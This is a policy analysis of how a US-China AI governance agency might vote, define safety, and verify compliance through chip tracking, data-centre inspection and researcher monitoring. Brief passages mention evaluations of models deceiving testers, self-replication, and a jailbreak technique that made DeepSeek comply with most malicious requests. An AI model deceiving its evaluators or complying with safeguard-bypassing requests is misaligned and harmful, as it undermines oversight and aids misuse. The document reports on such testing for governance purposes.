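Majority voting rules affect bargaining even when no vote is held. The body preparing to enforce the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty can decide by two-thirds, but it usually works by consensus. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) reports that the body took its first contested vote after 24 years, on whether countries with unpaid dues could help elect its head. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would require the treaty's future conference to delay any vote on a matter of substance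 for 24 hours while it seeks consensus. An objector who expects to lose that vote has a reason to compromise.

The most serious problem that voting rules leave open is how a powerful country will respond after losing a vote. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. Al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) recounts that Syria had opposed the change, and that Russia and Iran had tried to obstruct it. Later that year, a Russian-backed attempt to curb the new power failed by 82 to 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*. Russia and its allies also challenged the budget, which normally passes by consensus. Majority voting prevented deadlock, and investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, but Russia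 did not accept their findings.

An outvoted country can also leave. The International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27 in September 2018. Japan left the following June and resumed whaling in its own waters a day later.

In the ten-member example, 97% of proposals pass under the two-thirds rule, but China votes against almost half of those that pass. China's opposition might not matter much for a common test of dangerous capabilities, since the other nine members could use the test anyway. But a vote to cap training would achieve little if China ignored it, because China's compliance is the main thing the members want from its membership.

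### What the two plans would offer China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let China block almost any decision. Its two-member Executive Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body, so neither country could use the agency to impose a new policy on the other.

The effect of a deadlock between the United States and China would depend on the default outcome when they disagree. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so disagreement stops the run, which is the cautious result. But a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected secret site, also needs the council's consensus, so either country could hide cheating by blocking an inspection of a data centre on its own territory.

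The draft partly makes up for this by letting any party take "Protective Actions", from hacking to military strikes, on its own judgment. The council would review them only afterwards, so neither country would need the other's permission to respond to a violation. But making inspections harder to block would be much safer than relying on these actions when inspections fail.

Under Forethought's scheme, China would have a vote but could not block a decision alone, because even if it bought the whole 23% on sale, the other holders would still have 77%. The United States, with 52%, could block any decision.

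The founders could raise the threshold above 77%, which would let China block decisions alone without changing anyone's share of the vote. The International Monetary Fund's 85% rule gives the United States the same power. The founders could reserve the higher threshold for a few decisions, such as lowering the training limit, and keep two-thirds for the rest.

The scheme might also restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but they can't vote. If companies bought all of it and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, just enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, which would still limit the United States' power, but the draft treaty in his appendix leaves this condition out. China would have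 good reason to insist on restoring it.

Scher and colleagues would give China equal power over an agency that would demand a great deal from it, while Forethought would give China benefits and a voice in an agency that others control.

### Ways to limit a veto

The founders could keep some vetoes and remove those that do the most damage.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so 31 would have to object, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If Scher and colleagues' two-member council adopted this rule, neither member could block an inspection requested by the other. The proposal's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would still prevent endless harassment. China and the United States have both accepted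 the chemical weapons rule, but no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the rule is untested.

China wanted the test-ban treaty to make inspections harder to approve. The United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) records that China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, proposed requiring 30 votes on a council of 51, which would make every abstention count against an inspection. He also opposed using information from spies to justify inspections. The United States had wanted a stronger procedure for approving them, but the final treaty included the 30-vote rule.

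That concession helped to get China's signature in September 1996, but China has never ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which leaves France and Britain as the only ratifiers among the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, a rule that Sri Lanka's delegate warned in 1996 was "tantamount to creating a power of veto over the treaty". An AI charter that required both American and Chinese ratification would give each country the same kind of veto over whether the agency could open.

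Automatic triggers go further, because members agree on the response before they know who will break the rules. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain of a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions, and China and Russia agreed to this. Britain, France and Germany used the trigger in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. China and Russia couldn't veto their return, but they said the move had no legal force, and the trigger couldn't make them enforce the sanctions.

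A trigger would suit training limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, allow models that originally needed nine times that much compute. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Deadlock would therefore weaken the agreement over time. The charter could instead cut the limit automatically by two-thirds each year, to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, unless both countries agreed to pause the cuts. Since the draft also restricts research on better algorithms, smaller annual cuts might be enough.

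Another compromise is to let China or the United States veto collective punishment but nothing else. Inspectors would publish their findings without needing anyone's permission, and a majority would decide whether a country had broken the rules. The IAEA works roughly like this, since its board can report a violation by majority vote but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions. Baruch objected that violators could veto their own punishment, but that would matter less here because countries that supply chips could stop selling them to a violator without a collective decision.

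The founders would also have to prevent deadlock over appointments and budgets. No single country can block the adoption of a World Trade Organization ruling, but the United States disabled the organization's appeals system by refusing to approve new judges. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could similarly block the appointment of the technical body's head or the adoption of a budget. A charter could keep the current head in office and continue the previous year's budget until members agreed on replacements.

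### What giving up a veto costs

Each of these limits makes membership less attractive to the country that loses the veto. A government might join only if the benefits exceed the harm from being outvoted on something vital, multiplied by the chance of that happening. A full veto reduces that chance to zero. An agency without one has to offer larger benefits, such as chips, or reduce the potential harm by restricting what a majority may decide.

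China gave itself a veto when it could write an institution's rules. In 2010, members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to increase China's share of the votes, but the US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26% of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75%, so China can block them. Britain, France and Germany joined despite this veto.

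The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could give China an alternative to an AI agency whose other members might outvote it. WAICO's founding agreement commits members to "extensive consultation and joint contribution", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That phrase suggests a preference for consensus, but it does not establish how many votes China would have or whether it could block decisions.

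The United States has been just as protective. When smaller countries objected to the Security Council veto at the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the UN, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, warned that there would be no charter without it and tore up his copy. American companies do most frontier AI development, so if a majority voted for strict limits, much of the burden would fall on the United States. If each country had one vote, the countries that have signed WAICO's agreement would also form a large bloc. Washington would therefore most readily accept a charter that kept the American veto and removed China's, but those terms would give Beijing the least reason to join.

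## Whether Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by AI safety

A voting rule helps only if members agree on what they are voting about. Xi and Trump have both called for human control of AI, but their governments count different risks as safety risks, so a charter would have to specify which risks the agency covers.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate AI safety, which concerns accidents and unintended behaviour, from AI security, which concerns attackers. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. An example is *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) by Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which posted the English article with a Chinese translation. The English text refers to Trump's June 2026 order on "AI security" and to the part of Xi's July speech about "AI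 safety". The translation uses *anquan* in both places, so Chinese readers see two leaders discussing the same subject.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, but this is a minor obstacle. German *Sicherheit* also means both, and German officials still negotiate over reactor accidents and terrorism. It matters more that Chinese regulators group safety and security risks together. Xi Jinping's 2014 doctrine of "holistic" national security treats political security, including the Communist Party's hold on power, as the foundation of every other kind.

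China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. They ban content that could subvert the state or damage national unity, and they also cover discrimination, privacy and accuracy. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee turned them into tests with pass marks:

- At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
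- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

The committee's list of 31 risks ranges from subversion to unreliable medical information. Its document also warns developers about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for any of these.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity authorities published in September 2025, takes a broader view. It sorts risks into faults in the technology, harm from its use, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles, and it warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. But the framework is non-binding guidance. Graylin's impression that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information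 fits the binding rules much better than it fits this framework.

Later rules have kept this mixture. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring of AI risks. Draft rules on AI companions, which the cyberspace regulator published in December 2025, cover suicidal users, emotional dependence and threats to national security.

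### What the official documents cover

The Trump administration has largely dropped the word "safety". In June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. Because it must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, it would be an awkward American representative in an agency that wrote rules.

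The two governments published AI action plans three days apart in July 2025. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* contrasts the American aim of global dominance with China's thirteen recommendations for cooperation, which include a common framework for governing AI safety. The American plan treats China as an adversary, while the Chinese plan names no country. The plans are closer than their tone suggests, since the American one also supports research into controlling AI and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. According to Xiao, Trump's order and memorandum of June 2026 treat safety as part of national security and encourage companies and government to test frontier models together.

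Taken together, these documents and recent statements by officials give the following positions:

| Risk | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and the 2025 framework makes this a principle | The action plan supports research on control, and Bessent wants human judgment in command, but Trump opposes strong regulation |
| Biological and cyber misuse | The framework warns of both | These are CAISI's main concerns |
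| Non-state actors | The chair's statement from Shanghai in July 2026 calls for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminals | Bessent wants to keep the most capable models out of their hands |
| Military use | Agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agreed to the same principle, but wants its forces to adopt AI faster |
| Content | Binding rules protect the state, the Party's values and social stability | Federal agencies must buy models free of "ideological" bias, and CAISI tests Chinese models for Communist Party views |
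| Jobs | The framework lists changes to employment as a risk | The action plan promises retraining and research, and presents AI mainly as an opportunity for workers |
| Unequal access | A central theme of Chinese diplomacy | Promotes exports of American AI, but does not treat unequal access as a safety problem |

Washington and Beijing are closest on misuse by criminals and terrorists. In May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that this aim constrains outsiders but not the two states. That makes it easy for both to accept, much as the superpowers in 1956 accepted inspections that applied to other countries.

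Even here, the two governments would have trouble turning the aim into a rule. To carry out Bessent's plan fully, Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing model weights, while American companies mostly keep theirs private already. A Chinese official could support the goal and still object that the restriction would fall mostly on Chinese companies. China might prefer a rule about what models refuse to do, although users can remove such refusals from an open-weight model.

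The two governments differ less clearly over political content than the Chinese rules suggest. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered both political content and security. It found that the models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Each government would probably refuse to let an international agency judge the politics of its own country's models, so the two could agree to leave political content out of the agency's charter.

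Security is harder to set aside, because each government raises security concerns about the other's products. Xiao recounts that China's vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models and restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots. If an agency's mandate covered *anquan* in general, each country could ask it to condemn the other's exports. The founders could avoid this by listing the dangers the agency would cover, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, and leaving trade disputes to other bodies.

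### Who speaks for China on frontier risk

Foreign officials who want to discuss catastrophic risk often meet with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, and translates more literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.

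*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe the institute as a coalition whose main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. Several of them seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

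CnAISDA did not test models itself, but some of its members did. Singer and colleagues name the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. These members tested for problems ranging from whether a model damaged China's national image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals, and the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Another member, a ministry body that works with the chip industry, may be there to represent chip companies' interests.

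The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear. They suspect that Beijing backed the association mostly to have a voice in international discussions. The arrangement also lets Chinese leaders hear foreign proposals without having to answer for them.

CnAISDA's experts could help negotiators agree on a test for biological risk, but they could not order DeepSeek to run it. China's cyberspace regulator has that kind of power over public chatbots. An international agency could learn from CnAISDA what some of China's best-informed scientists think, but it would also need a commitment from the regulator.

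Washington has a version of the same problem, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about frontier models work in companies, universities and research groups, while governments make the decisions. CAISI is part of the government, but it too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Xiao proposes regular meetings of a joint technical group and wants scientists to be able to attend them without risking later trouble over travel or politics.

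### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Xi's state visit in September 2026 shows how easily the two governments can describe the same agreement differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said Xi "seemed to like" it.

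Xinhua's Chinese-language list of the summit's results uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence and includes no agreement to change it. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the difference, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American side's choice of term. The reply politely avoided both adopting the name and contradicting Trump.

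The dispute did no visible harm to the dialogue, since both sides knew which technology they were discussing. But the new name would cause problems in a charter. Developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Under Washington's new usage, an agreement against superintelligence, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would apply to the chatbots people already use.

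American usage is not settled either. At the end of September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order left existing laws unchanged. In early December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

Washington and Beijing have lived with a more serious mismatch since 1979. In the English text of their communiqué on diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". The ambiguity helped because both governments wanted to postpone an argument. It would not work for inspectors, who need to know whether a particular data centre or model falls under the rules. An agency's founders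 could define its scope by measurable features, such as training compute or scores on agreed tests, and let each country use its own name for the technology.

The two sides also differed on what the dialogue was for, and this disagreement matters far more to an agency than the name does. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that the countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American chip controls are the obvious example of guarding against China. Diao Daming, a Renmin University scholar quoted by Chinese state radio, expected the dialogue to give global AI governance "twin-engine" leadership. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not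 lead to global governance at all.

### What developers test and publish

Developers' behaviour is better evidence of priorities than speeches. The leading American companies publish long reports with their main models. These reports usually cover biological and cyber risks and whether the model tries to deceive its testers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Most American frontier developers have a written policy on what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

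Chinese companies have published much less. Anthropic's low count of Chinese laboratories with published safety results comes from a competitor, but other evidence also suggests that few have published. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve companies with frontier safety policies in December 2025, and none was Chinese, although Z.ai had pledged at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models and be more open about safety, but outsiders can learn little from these commitments until the companies publish their test results.

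Some Chinese work is detailed. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for several extreme risks, including help with weapons, deception and self-replication. For each risk, it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable level. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. An agency could adopt a similar scheme fairly easily, because it resembles the thresholds in American companies' policies. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to its paper on the R1 model when Nature published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

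The variation within each country is also large. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads and which campaigns for strict controls, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got about a D, as did China's Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of the eight scored above a D on preparing for AI that could escape human control. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive laboratory would do badly. They still suggest that three companies raise the American average considerably.

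American companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 after about six weeks. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot was more careful with K3.1 Pro than Z.ai was with GLM-5.3. A common minimum standard would therefore change the behaviour of some companies in both countries.

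### Enough agreement for a narrow agency, or only words

The overlap could support an agency with a short list of tasks. Both governments say they fear terrorists with advanced AI, cyberattacks on vital systems and AI that people cannot control. Xi raised human control in Shanghai in July 2026, in Shenzhen in November and at the White House in between, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi urges US, China to keep AI under human control* (2026). Governments can run an agency together even if they want it for different reasons. For example, the Soviet Union supported limits on nuclear exports although it disagreed with the United States on most other issues.

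Xiao suggests that in their bilateral dialogue the two countries could name categories of infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled attacks, draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable uses of AI in hacking, and compare methods for testing and incident reporting. They would separately have to decide which test results are safe to share. Xiao thinks protecting children and helping workers adapt might be the least sensitive subjects. Discussing them may build goodwill, but countries can mostly deal with them at home, so they are a weak reason to create an agency for frontier AI.

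A sceptic can reply that both governments have said these things for years without making their developers do much about them. China sets pass marks for how often AI models give politically acceptable answers, but none for whether they help with biological weapons. Washington relies on voluntary testing, and Trump rejects strong regulation. Both governments also gain from sounding responsible. Beijing can present itself to developing countries as a builder of global rules, and Fudan University quotes Bessent's hope of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spreading them around the world. On this view, a joint agency would issue an impressive declaration, then stall when someone proposed a test that a leading American or Chinese developer might fail.

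The sceptic has a strong case against licensing and training limits, which neither government has imposed on its own industry, but a weaker one against common tests and incident reports. Laboratories in both countries already run similar tests, and the governments could compare results without accepting each other's politics. Governments have also occasionally gone further in practice than in their official statements. Washington used export controls against Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026, and Chinese authorities have reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. But both measures might be motivated more by national advantage than by concern about catastrophe, and governments that restrict models for advantage could lift the restrictions just when an agency needed them.

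China's pre-launch tests would give a clear sign of which view is right. If regulators required models to pass tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and held back a popular Chinese model that failed, they would show that Beijing acts on its warnings about extreme risks even when doing so hurts a Chinese company. Washington would show the same by delaying a leading American company's model because testers could not reliably control it, even though no foreign rival was likely to steal or misuse it.

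The incident channel will provide another test. Each government will readily report the other's accidents, so the reports that matter are those about its own companies, especially any that arrive before journalists have the story. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could also run the same dangerous-capability tests on the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, and publish the scores together. They would not need special access from any company. If the two governments would not allow even that, they would be very unlikely to let an agency test their companies' private models.

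## Whether each side could check the other's compliance

A charter that bound the United States and China would do little good if each suspected the other of cheating. Each would need to know where the other's AI chips were and what they were running. If the rules restricted research, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, each would also need to know what the other's scientists were working on.

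*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article that builds on its findings concludes that checking compliance is possible but not trivial. That seems fair for large data centres but too optimistic for research.

### Who would do the checking

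Spy agencies can start monitoring without anyone's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government can't easily show its evidence to other countries without exposing its sources. Inspectors from the rival country would look hardest for cheating, but their hosts would suspect them of stealing secrets. An international agency's inspectors would arouse less suspicion. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such an agency might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. One compromise they suggest is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

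Scher and colleagues would use all three. Their technical body would collect declarations, coordinate inspections, and pass all its findings to the United States and China, which would each judge compliance independently. Other members would mostly rely on the two countries to catch each other's violations, which is reasonable unless the two agree to overlook them.

### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three jobs: getting new chips into monitored sites, preventing misuse there, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

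New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a data centre. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would update a register of their chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The allies could do much of the factory inspection without China, but they could not count Huawei's chips inside Chinese factories.

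Inspectors would have more trouble with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

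Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment. Very large sites also need heavy power lines. A government could try to hide one inside an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters too.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check on chips after a sale. In a video walkthrough, an auditor directs someone with a camera through the data centre, a method the paper rates as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask the buyer to return particular chips at short notice, which would show that the buyer still had them.

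### What sixteen chips could do

Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a fast, low-precision number format. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, in about a week, and 10^24, the level at which it bans training, in about two years.

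| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Yes |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Perhaps |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | No |

These speeds are optimistic for the developer. Each run would take about two and a half times as long at the slower speed common in training with higher-precision numbers.

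A site with 16 chips could easily break the approval rule without anyone noticing, but would take a very long time to complete a banned run. A site with around 100 chips is more worrying. Its chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, fit in a few racks, and make up less than one in 10,000 of the chips in China that Epoch AI could not trace to a company. Scher and colleagues would give countries 100 days to bring every site with more than 100 chips under monitoring, which is only slightly less time than a site of about that size would need for a banned run.

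The low limit leaves some room for error, though, because a small secret site could break it without getting far beyond it. A site with 100 chips would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, and about 32 years to reach 10^26. A site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 in four months, but it would be large enough to be seen by satellite.

Better algorithms would steadily use up this margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the two-year job on 16 chips would take eight months after one year of progress and 27 days after three years. At that point a single H100 could do it in about 14 months, and no plausible inspectorate could find every one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, immediately saved about as much compute as two years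 of ordinary improvement.

A limit on compute therefore stays effective only if the parties also slow research on algorithms or keep lowering the limit. A slowdown in research would be hard to check, and repeatedly lowering the limit would eventually bring ordinary computers under the rules.

### Checking what the chips do

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see what they are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear plants between visits. An AI agency could use cameras and seals to show that nobody had removed chips, but it would need other methods to tell whether the chips were training a banned model.

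Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one would still have to beat the others:

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into the chips | The code and data that each chip used | Probably open to hacking, and better versions may require new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some could fit existing equipment, but the strongest need redesigned parts |
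| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the total computing matches what the operator declared | Could fit existing chips, but would be imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows and will report | Usable quickly, with unclear reliability |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Usable quickly, with unclear reliability |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages turn up | In use, but hard for other countries to confirm |

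The technical layers could work together roughly as follows:

1. The operator of a data centre declares what it ran, including the code, the data and the resulting model, in a form that keeps them confidential.
2. Network taps record a random sample of the traffic between its chips.
3. A separate group of secure computers reruns random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Sensors estimate how much computing the site did in total, to reveal any large job the operator left out.
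5. The inspectors receive a small amount of information, ideally just whether the site passed.

The third step needs computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and secure the machines so that it can trust the result. The inspected side would control what leaves the room so that nobody could take a model out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors still have to decide whether the work was allowed.

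Trust is an even bigger problem for features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. American inspectors would worry about hidden functions in Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials already worry about Nvidia's. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Scher and colleagues think features secure enough for this purpose are two to five years away. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

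Some cruder methods would be available sooner. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could still serve customers, but large training runs there would be impractical. This method would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts such research. As a last resort, the operator could switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm.

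### Checking what researchers do

A new algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics, so inspectors have to watch people and their code. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview them, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

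*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes further checks on researchers' code and data. Software could compare the algorithms in a training run with known ones, so that no foreign official had to read the code. If the rules limited AI-written training data, inspectors could scan for it. Some of these methods need more research, and members might struggle to define which improvements to ban.

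Insiders would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. American AI employees already criticise their companies in public, and many signed July's letter on pacing. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could face prosecution under an espionage law that Beijing broadened in 2023. Beijing would also see a promise of asylum as an invitation to spy. The United States therefore could not treat silence from Chinese staff as proof of compliance, and China would feel that the United States was giving away less.

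Automating AI research would weaken verification methods that rely on human witnesses in both countries. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to a version of Google's Gemini, so projects like these have many potential witnesses. If AI agents did most of the research, a secret project might need only a few trusted people. Developers could train the agents to report violations, but a government that wanted to cheat could undo that training.

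### Why inspection can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection must be open enough to show whether a state is cheating without threatening that state's security. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the two sides may then fail to reach an agreement even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

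One of their cases is Iraq, which had to admit UN weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings in 1998. Governments that watched this had good reason to wonder whether foreign intelligence agencies might also get the information that inspectors collect.

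An AI inspection could create similar dangers. A register of data centres would help an enemy choose targets for cyberattacks or missiles, and an inspector near the servers might help steal a model. If inspections showed that China was further behind than Americans had thought, Washington might decide it no longer needed an agreement. The weaker side usually has more to fear from inspection, because it relies more on its rival's uncertainty. That is one reason China has long kept the size of its nuclear arsenal secret.

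### How Washington and Moscow handled it

The Soviet Union refused most foreign inspection for decades. In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union be allowed to fly over each other's territory, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The two countries first agreed to limits that they could check from outside. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, partly because outsiders could not reliably detect them. In the 1972 agreements on missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were checking.

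Moscow accepted much closer inspection in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, each country could keep inspectors outside a factory on the other's territory, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors could not enter the factory, but they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and, in some cases, X-ray them. They only had to determine whether a vehicle held a banned missile, which they could do without learning how the factory built the permitted ones.

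The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons went further. In a classified agreement, the two countries exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their weapons, and they shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Hosts escorted inspectors throughout their visits. Both sides gave up similar secrets, and each could already see many of the other's bases from space, so the exchange did not greatly favour either.

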